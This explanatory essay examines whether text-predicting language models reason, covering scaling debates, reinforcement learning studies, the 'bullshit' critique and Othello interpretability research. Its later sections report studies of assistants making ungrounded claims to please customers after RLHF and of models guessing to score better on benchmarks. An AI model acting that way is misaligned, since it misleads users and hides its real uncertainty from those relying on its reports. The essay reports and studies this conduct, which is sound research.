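Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, compares training with evolution to answer some critics, who say that a system built to predict text only ever predicts text. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Yet someone working on a math problem is thinking about math, not about reproduction or even about how good grades lead to a good job and eventually to children. A monk can take a vow of celibacy, though his brain evolved for reproduction.

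Alexander then adds a second level, the learning that happens within a brain. Evolution produced brains that learn because the genome is too small to contain your native language or your mother's face. According to a theory called predictive coding, brains do much of this learning by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting the connections between neurons when they are wrong. A child learns to add partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". In this analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. If that is right, people are predictors in much the same sense that language models are. Alexander admits that comparing token prediction with reproduction mixes up the two levels, but thinks it makes the point easier to grasp.

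The analogy is a good argument against inferring "does nothing but predict" from "trained to predict". People are a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

The comparison with natural selection is weak evidence that language models think, because natural selection also produced ferns, which can't do math. If a training goal doesn't describe the system it produces, it can't guarantee that the system is intelligent. For evidence, Alexander's side needs the argument from loss, which gives a reason why predicting text in particular should require reasoning.

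A critic could also point to differences between people and language models. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly, over trillions of tokens, while natural selection acts on whole organisms and can pass on only a genome. We should therefore expect a base model to stay closer to its training goal than people do to theirs, and GPT-2's reply to the question about the president of 1880 looks like exactly what it was trained to produce. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, whereas the text in pretraining stays the same whatever the network predicts. Agents that run programs and receive the results are more like the child. Neuroscientists still argue about how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains. If it explains little, the claim that people are also predictors is weaker, but the monk is still a good example.

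### Whether feasible training gets far enough

An argument about perfect prediction may have no bearing on any system that people can build. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divides the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding data and computing power.
2. The loss might go on falling until only true randomness is left.
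3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The loss falls fast enough, and each fall adds enough intelligence, for this to matter in practice.

nostalgebraist, who writes under that name and ran a popular chatbot built on GPT-2 and its successors, accepts everything except step 4. Suppose a noticeably smarter model needs ten times as much computing power. Then developers will build it. If it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times as much, they never will, even if steps 1 to 3 are true. The abilities people care about might also sit in the very last sliver of loss, where no test could even measure the improvement.

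Gwern had the same worry and found the argument from perfect prediction too much like a magic trick. Gwern thought there might not be enough text in the world, or that networks might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it gained new abilities with an affordable increase in size.

nostalgebraist was not convinced that GPT-3 was so different. When OpenAI tested it by putting worked examples in the prompt, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a network 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Perhaps the prompts had failed to bring out what GPT-3 could do, or perhaps the extra size had added very little. The essay predicted that larger models would be useful but banal, and would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. nostalgebraist added notes a few months later, withdrawing full endorsement and mentioning early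 results from a large set of tests in which some skills appeared suddenly at around 100 billion adjustable numbers.

In an essay on scaling, Gwern estimates that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits, and the GPT-3 figure is almost certainly in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by only about a quarter. The change in ability therefore came from a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought, which makes the case for scaling stronger than it looks in the essay.

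nostalgebraist's essay was wrong as a forecast. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and the increase in computing power was modest by the essay's standards. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That is less than about 320 times the figure Gwern gives for GPT-3, an increase of less than about two and a half factors of ten.

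This doesn't fully confirm step 4, because developers also improved their data and methods, and these models had a great deal of post-training, whereas nostalgebraist was writing about models that only predict text.

### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

Another objection is that a system trained to imitate human writing can't become better than the writers. For example, a system that perfectly predicted a mediocre chess player's moves would play mediocre chess.

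Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "15,347 = 103 × 149". The person who made the list picked two primes and multiplied them. A model predicting the page from left to right is given the product first and has to find the factors. With very large primes, no known method for ordinary computers can do this in a reasonable time, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it. He uses the example to argue that the intelligence needed to predict text isn't limited to that of the writer.

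AGI Friday gives a medical version of this argument, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write down what happens to patients with a new disease that no one understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctor only needed a thermometer to write "fever", but a model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict the word reliably. Text is full of passages like this, in which the next word depends on what happened in the world and the writer only had to record it.

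Yudkowsky's argument rebuts the claim that human ability is a natural stopping point for models, but it doesn't show that a model will get good at a hard task. If a model is trained on notes that describe only a few patients, it may predict them best by remembering that coughs and fevers often go together.

Chess also provides direct evidence. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the moves of players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. When set to choose its most probable moves, the network played at about 1,500. The players made different mistakes, so the move most of them would favor was often better than any single player's move. However, a network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play much better than they did, perhaps because their mistakes were too alike.

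The objection is partly right. Even if a base model had identified the disease from the case notes, it would continue a doctor's diagnosis with what the doctor would probably have written, including any mistakes. As nostalgebraist notes, much of the skill of predicting text lies in guessing which errors the current writer will make. A base model may therefore contain knowledge that its output doesn't show. Post-training is meant to get the model to use that knowledge, and one form of it, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, doesn't involve imitating a human writer.

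### What reinforcement learning adds

Pachocki describes everything after pretraining as elicitation, the drawing out of abilities that the base model already has. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They took base models and versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, and gave both the same problems in mathematics, programming and the interpretation of images. Instead of one attempt at each problem, the models got up to several hundred, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

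1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With one attempt, the reinforcement-trained models did better. With enough attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

For example, suppose a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of ten problems, and reinforcement learning turns it into a model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model should score 1 percent and the trained model 60 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model should solve 92 percent, while the trained model still solves 60 percent. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, at least as developers then practiced it, makes a model more likely to use methods it already had and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

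Some of the base models' success could be luck. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the competitions used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems and found some with correct reasoning, and a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. The reinforcement-trained model then stayed ahead of the base model on competition mathematics, however many attempts they allowed.

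In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested the effect of longer training by running a small model through more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest.

I would put even less weight on the word "elicitation" for long tasks.

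A solution might take 1,000 steps, each of which has to be right. If a base model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting them all right is less than one in 10⁴⁵, too low for any realistic number of attempts to produce a solution. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 99.9 percent per step, the chance rises to 37 percent. The base model could already do each step, but the ability to solve the whole problem is, in practice, new.

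Figures from the companies show how much post-training can do with a fixed base. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of various models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports these numbers for OpenAI's models:

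| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15 to 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, not a reasoning model, had a better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the better base model raised the typical probability of the right token only from about 40.5 to 41.6 percent. So pretraining and reinforcement learning both add ability, and in this period reinforcement learning added more. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same pattern across the industry, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times faster among reasoning models than among others.

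These results weaken the critic's argument whether the ability to solve competition problems comes from predicting text or from reinforcement learning. If base models already have the ability, then predicting text teaches more than patterns among words, which counts against premise 2. If reinforcement learning creates it, premise 1 is doubtful, because the systems don't get their abilities from predicting text. The critic's best reply is that neither kind of training produces real reasoning, but that is no longer an argument about where the abilities come from.

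### The fall in loss since early 2026

For about three years, better prediction contributed little to OpenAI's progress. Cotra and Denain fit two straight lines to the company's figures and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The argument from loss implies that new abilities should have followed this faster decline, so the change provides a new test of the argument.

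They did follow. Pachocki reports that GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought, but the major mathematical results came only once the loss had fallen from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.76. In bits, that fall is about 0.22 per token. Learning roughly 2,000 skills could account for it, if each lowered the loss as much as addition did in the example above. Learning many facts about how OpenAI's programmers name their variables could also account for it, because the company measures loss on its own code. The average loss doesn't show which of these the models learned.

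Mowshowitz similarly cautions that lower loss may not have caused the models' better mathematics, since nearly everything else about them improved over the same months. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden bend in the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measures loss, but he doubts it.

A fairly ordinary explanation for the bend, given by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist similarly asks whether a recent speedup at Anthropic is just the result of adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If both are right, neither company's speedup needs a new kind of progress to explain it. That wouldn't weaken the argument from loss,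 which concerns the abilities that come with better prediction, however developers achieve it.

Anthropic's own figures, like OpenAI's, show lower loss alongside higher ability. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. This is again only a correlation, but it comes from a second company with different data.

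It is much harder to predict from this argument which abilities will appear, and when. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that mathematical and cybersecurity skills would emerge at the losses where they did. He expects more new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki also doesn't know how much of the remaining loss is randomness that no model could remove, so nobody can say how close these systems are to the perfect predictor in Gwern's argument.

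## The charge that language models bullshit, and the reply that bullshitters are intelligent

A base model is trained to predict what a writer put next, and writers are often wrong. The model learns to continue an astrology column as an astrologer would, and being right about the planets doesn't improve its predictions there. Some philosophers conclude that language models are bullshitters, in the technical sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*.

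### Frankfurt's distinction

A liar has to keep track of the truth. If you spend the rent money and tell your landlord that the bank lost the payment, you need a view about what really happened, because you are trying to lead the landlord away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need a view about what is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the country's great and blessed founders. The orator doesn't much care what the audience believes about the founders, as long as they think the orator is a patriot.

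Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit need not misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, but that the bullshitter does have to hide "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* argues that a liar, by contrast, mainly deceives people about whether a statement is true, and conceals the lying only as a means to that end. Bullshit can therefore be true, as when a politician praises a town's people without knowing anything about them and happens to be right.

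Others think Frankfurt overstated the bullshitter's indifference to truth. In *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) describe a view on which bullshitters care about truth, but only loosely. Someone who exaggerates in a job interview, for instance, will usually avoid claims the employer can check.

On either view, the definition is about what a speaker cares about. It leaves open how clever the speaker is.

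### ChatGPT as a bullshitter

Raphaël Millière's Nautilus essay *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) applied the idea to GPT-3 within months of its release. Millière called the model an "artificial bullshit engine". He granted that it did not intend to deceive or convince anyone, but thought it resembled a human bullshitter because it had no intrinsic concern for truth. Like good bullshitters, GPT-3 mixed accurate and inaccurate statements, so nobody could rely on its answers without checking them.

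Millière didn't infer that GPT-3 lacked ability. In the same essay, he credits it with an impressive amount of implicit knowledge about the world, and perhaps with its own form of competence in handling meaning. He got it to write a philosophy essay by picking the best of several attempts, and colleagues thought the result could pass for a first-year undergraduate's.

The best-known version of the charge is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Both involve indifference to truth, but only in hard bullshit does the speaker also intend to mislead the audience about what he or she is doing. A student who pads an essay to seem well read produces hard bullshit, while someone who chatters to fill a silence produces soft bullshit.

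Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, and its designers wanted text that resembles human writing, accurate or not. A rock has no intention to tell the truth either, but they point out that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like assertions.

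Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing a function, and that functions are directed at goals in the same way intentions are. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, then in some sense it tries to pass for someone with beliefs and goals. They admit that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

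Both halves of the argument for soft bullshit have problems. A speaking clock has no intentions, and "the time is ten past four" looks like an assertion, but it would be odd to call the clock a bullshitter, because its makers tied every announcement to an accurate timekeeper. The important question is whether something in the process keeps the words accurate. The second half relies on a claim about design that fits a base model better than an assistant, since developers also train assistants on problems with checkable answers. Hicks and colleagues reply that connecting chatbots to databases and mathematics programs hasn't worked very well, but GeneGPT's results with genetics databases suggest that it sometimes works very well.

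### A model that checks its answers

Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, thinks that Hicks and colleagues are broadly right but can't apply Frankfurt's definition so directly, because a bullshitter has to say something. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", but the wind isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If a language model has no intentions, it may not be a speaker, in which case it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

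Fisher therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't mention mental states. It means answering a request for facts without having assessed whether the answer is true or false. A poem written on request doesn't count, because the request wasn't for facts.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT placed it in the summer of 1992 and described Major climbing out soaked and smiling. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Other users could still get invented accounts, so the improvement wasn't reliable, but the two answers illustrate Fisher's main claim that models can bullshit but don't have to. Developers could have a program check each answer against other sources before the user sees it, or send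 factual questions to a search engine or calculator. The answer might still be false, but it wouldn't be bullshit, just as someone who trusts a bad encyclopedia is mistaken but isn't bullshitting.

Fisher assumes that a model which simply generates the next word has not assessed truth, so the checking has to come from an added procedure. This is doubtful, because people seldom use such a procedure either. If someone asks you for the capital of France, you say "Paris" without checking. This isn't bullshit, because your memory is reliable on the point and you would have hesitated if the question had been about Burkina Faso. A network's answers might also depend on an internal sign of whether it has the relevant information, and researchers can test for that.

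### What a good bullshitter has to know

Neither Millière nor Fisher argues that an indifferent speaker can't think. Hicks and colleagues come closer by quoting Chirag Shah and Emily Bender's remark that "no reasoning is involved" when models get sums or questions about time right. In popular debate, people often conclude that there is no intelligence behind what a chatbot writes because it is only bullshitting.

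The reply is that a speaker can be indifferent to truth and still be intelligent, because indifference to truth concerns the speaker's aims, not their abilities. Frankfurt's orator may be highly intelligent, and a barrister can argue brilliantly for whichever side hires them.

Bullshitting well is also difficult. Suppose a student takes an oral exam on a novel without having read it. The student must work out from the questions roughly what happens in the book, choose claims that would be true of most novels of the period, keep later answers consistent with earlier ones, and back away from a claim when the examiner looks doubtful. This takes some understanding of novels, and of what this examiner knows and is likely to check.

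A student who is bluffing has to know more when the examiner knows more. A friend who hasn't read the book will accept almost anything, but a specialist will catch most made-up claims, so the student has to stay closer to the truth. Fooling a panel of specialists for a whole day would take something close to expertise. The argument from loss has the same structure, with the training text in the role of the examiner.

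### Studies of skill at bullshitting

*Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (Turpin, Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who bullshit well are more intelligent, in two studies of 483 and 534 undergraduates. Participants rated how well they knew ten concepts. Six were real, such as general relativity, and four were invented, such as "subjunctive scaling" and "neural acceptance". Claiming to know the invented ones counted as willingness to bullshit.

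Some participants then wrote the most convincing explanation they could of each concept. They were told to make something up if they didn't know the concept, and not to worry about the truth. Other participants rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations were. The writers also took a vocabulary test and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which people complete visual patterns.

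Better bullshitters scored higher on both tests. Turpin and colleagues call this a "modest positive association" in a passage of their paper quoted in *Bullshitting as a signal of intelligence* (2021), a post on an economics blog. In the second study, raters also judged how intelligent each writer was, and these judgments were strongly linked to bullshitting skill. Turpin and colleagues think their study probably overstated this link because the raters knew nothing else about the writers.

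A later study in Slovakia puts numbers on these relationships. Janičík and Čavojová (2025), in *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter*, gave the same invented concepts to 390 adults, whom an agency had recruited to fill quotas for age, gender and education. Sixty-seven psychology students rated the explanations. Skill at bullshitting had these correlations with other measures, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

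| Measure | Correlation with skill at bullshitting |
|---|---|
| Verbal ability, from a test of word analogies | 0.35 |
| Originality of ideas in a creativity task | 0.21 |
| Number of ideas in the same task | 0.18 |
| How often people said they bullshit to impress others | 0.00 |
| How intelligent the raters thought the writer was | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.35 is real but allows many exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the one with the higher verbal ability will be the better bullshitter about 61 percent of the time. Verbal ability and creativity together accounted for only 13 percent of the differences in bullshitting skill. The 0.87 figure is less informative than it looks because the same raters judged both the explanation and its author, so their two ratings partly reflect the same impression.

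Kara-Yakoubian says in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence* (Dolan, 2021) that skill at bullshitting and willingness to do it were independent in the 2021 studies, and that smarter participants were less willing. She suggests that they may be better at judging when it will work. The economics blogger thinks this is a problem for the idea that people bullshit to signal intelligence, since the most intelligent people should then be the most willing. Littrell and colleagues also found that people who reported more frequent bullshitting scored lower on tests of cognitive ability, though the Slovak study found no such link with verbal ability.

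These studies support the reply for people. The ability to produce convincing nonsense on demand is, if anything, weak evidence of intelligence. But the studies compare people with one another, and the correlation might not hold for machines. People who are quick at mental arithmetic also tend to do well on intelligence tests, yet a pocket calculator is faster than any of them and isn't intelligent.

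### Talk that takes little thought

A critic can also question whether convincing talk takes much thought even from people. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Better Babblers* (2017) that much of what people say consists of "low order correlations". After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together and which combinations sound good. Most students get an exam question wrong when the answer differs from what those associations suggest. Hanson called this babbling, and found plenty of it in polite conversation, inspirational talks and the remarks of public intellectuals on subjects they don't understand.

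Sarah Constantin applied the idea to GPT-2 in a 2019 essay, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. OpenAI's published samples looked normal when she skimmed them, but she found contradictions when she concentrated. In one, a herd of unicorns is named for its distinctive horn, but each animal has four horns in the next sentence. In a battle scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances couldn't find anything wrong even when she asked them to look. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with readers who weren't concentrating, and that sounding intelligent doesn't require the ability to reason. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority couldn't solve a simple math problem.

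She probably goes too far in saying that conversation reveals nothing about intelligence. In the Slovak study, raters' impressions of a writer's intelligence correlated at 0.31 with the writer's verbal ability. On the same assumptions as before, whichever of two writers seemed smarter would have the higher verbal ability about 60 percent of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for hiring decisions.

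Scott Alexander took up the comparison with people that February, in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*. A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was just a brute-force statistical pattern matcher that blends up the internet and serves the result. Alexander thought this described people too, since they also learn by finding patterns in what they take in and produce new combinations of them. GPT-2 had also learned to translate and summarize a little, although nobody had trained it for either task.

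If people can chat, flatter and write mediocre essays without thinking, then a chatbot's ability to do so is poor evidence that it thinks. But the same people can think when they concentrate, so babbling is also poor evidence that a model can't. Alexander may be right that people are pattern matchers, but that doesn't settle whether models think either, because pattern matchers can learn different things. A system that had learned how days work would notice the problem with the dusk, while one that had learned only that "morning" goes with "mist" would not.

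Hanson's exam question is a more useful test than fluency because word associations don't lead to the right answer. GPT-2 would have failed most such exams. Models that prove theorems pass difficult ones in mathematics, and chain of thought lets them use more steps on a hard question than on small talk, which GPT-2 couldn't do.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The reply does defeat the inference from "it bullshits" to "it can't think", because human bullshitters can think.

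The example of a student bluffing through an oral exam doesn't show that a bullshitting model thinks. We assume there is a mind behind the student's performance because we know a lot about students. This one learned to talk by dealing with people and things, and has read and understood other novels, so the bluffing draws on intelligence gained elsewhere. A model may have learned to sound right in some other way, and we need evidence about the model to find out.

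Some very simple programs already produce bullshit that impresses people, even though the programs don't understand art or physics. Psychologists who study "pseudo-profound bullshit" use sentences that a computer assembles at random from buzzwords. Dolan quotes one in which a blossoming of interconnectedness will bring humanity to the "quantum soup". Many people rate such sentences as at least somewhat profound. In the doctoral thesis *Dazzled and Confused*, Turpin found that bullshit titles made abstract art seem more profound, and that the best predictor of whether people fell for bullshit was how beautiful they found it.

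How far convincing talk is evidence of thought depends on who is listening and how carefully they check. A single sentence about quantum soup is no evidence, however good it sounds, but a long technical conversation in which specialists look for mistakes and find few is considerable evidence, since they would catch random buzzwords within a minute. But a speaker that does this well is getting most things right, so "bullshit" is a strange word for what it's doing unless its accuracy is accidental.

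### What training and testing reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models make things up that doesn't require indifference to truth. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from grammar or general knowledge and can only know them if it has seen them. The paper proves that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least roughly a fifth of them wrong, provided its probabilities are well calibrated (they match how often it is right).

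A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess therefore has some chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none, so a model scores better on average by always guessing, even at a birthday, where its chance of being right is one in 365. Developers who compete on such tests will tend to prefer models that guess.

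They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75 percent.

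OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but subtracting a point for each mistake gives it a score of −51, compared with −4 for the newer model.

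People respond to similar incentives. Littrell and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist John Petrocelli, who found that people bullshitted more when they felt obliged to give an opinion and when they thought they could get away with it. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" creates both conditions.

### Whether models register their own uncertainty

A model that was wholly indifferent to truth would have no use for an estimate of whether it was right, but several studies have found that models have such estimates. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic's models to answer questions and then give the probability that each answer was true. On many tasks, the large models' estimates were well calibrated, meaning that when they gave an answer about a 70 percent chance of being true, it was right about 70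 percent of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model was also well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, but that post-training made its calibration clearly worse.

That result fits poorly with the view of Hicks and colleagues that the indifference to truth comes from a design that aims at likely text. Training for likely text produced good estimates of accuracy, and training the model to be pleasant to talk to made those estimates worse.

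Farquhar and colleagues (2024) measured uncertainty without asking the model about it, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They had a model answer the same question several times, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of probability that goes to meaning c. If every answer amounts to "Paris", H is zero. If the answers spread evenly over five different cities, H is about 1.6. Given one right answer and one wrong one, this measure picked out the wrong one about 79 percent of the time, averaged over various models and subjects. It doesn't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently.

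Having an estimate isn't the same as acting on it, and there the charge of bullshit has better support. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues compare a model's beliefs with its claims. They estimate the belief from the probability that the model gives to an answer when the researchers put the question in multiple-choice form, then record whether it asserts the same thing to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

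BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An honest speaker claims what they believe, so r is close to 1 and the index is near zero. A consistent liar claims the opposite, which makes r close to −1, and the index is again near zero. The index approaches 1 only for someone whose claims have nothing to do with their beliefs, which is Frankfurt's distinction in one line of algebra.

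In one of their experiments, an assistant helped customers choose products in a simulated shop, where it sometimes lacked information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the index rose from just under 0.4 to more than 0.6. The assistant more often told customers without grounds that a product had the feature, and the customers were more satisfied. Its estimates of the facts changed much less than its claims did, so the training had mostly made it less likely to report those estimates.

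This is good evidence that some assistants bullshit, but it doesn't support the view that models contain only patterns among words. The index measures the gap between what a system claims and what it takes to be true, and a system that took nothing to be true would have no such gap.

A skeptic could object that the "belief" here is only another output, the answer to a different question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) instead looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They found signals that respond to the names of athletes, films, cities and songs about which the model can recall facts, and other signals that respond to unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the signal for unfamiliar names, the model tended to decline questions about familiar ones. Strengthening the signal for familiar names often made it invent details about people who don't exist.

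They had identified these signals using the base model, so training on text had already produced them, and post-training then used them to teach the assistant when to decline. An assistant that works this way makes a crude assessment before it answers, which Fisher thought would require an added procedure. But it is assessing whether it recognizes a name, and it can recognize a name and still get the facts wrong.

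## What researchers find inside models trained to predict text

Ferrando and colleagues changed signals inside a Gemma model to study the process behind its answers. Premises 2 and 5 conflict on what such a process is like. If learning to predict text yields only patterns among words, researchers should find many word associations inside a model. If good prediction requires some of the abilities people used to write the text, they should also find mechanisms for tracking a situation, working out intermediate answers or planning ahead. They have found both, sometimes in the same model during the same task.

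### Reading a network's activity and changing it

As text passes through a network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some property from those numbers. To find out whether a network keeps track of who is speaking in a play, they would record its activations over many scenes, train the probe on activations labeled with the correct speaker, and test it on new scenes.

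If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. You can estimate a car's speed from the heat of its exhaust pipe, but warming the pipe won't make the car go faster. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself. The moves of a board game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the position from any record of the moves, even if the network never did.

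Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations while it runs and observing the effect on the output. If they swap one piece of information for another and the output changes as the new information implies, later parts of the network must depend on that information.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known study to use both methods is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which is based on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can therefore change discs far across the board, and a legal square may become illegal a turn later.

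Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, since the four center squares start full. Its main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves. The network never received a board, the rules, or any hint that square C4 is next to B4.

On new games, the trained network's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

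They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, while a nonlinear one can do more complicated calculations. These were the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 110,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
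| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so most of the calculation of the board's state happened in the trained network, not in the probe.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed, let the network continue, and compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. They repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the network can't have remembered what to do in them, and the average was 0.06 errors.

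The poor results from linear probes left some doubt about how the network stored the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe for that was right up to 99.6 percent of the time. This is efficient because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when the position is described from the mover's side. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the network's stored board by adding a vector to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors.

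The result extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board.

There is also evidence that the Othello network uses shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict the moves. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

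Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave Othello models further training to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to choose legal moves, which is all their original training had rewarded. They also found that the models often failed to use the board when learning an unfamiliar task from only 100 examples.

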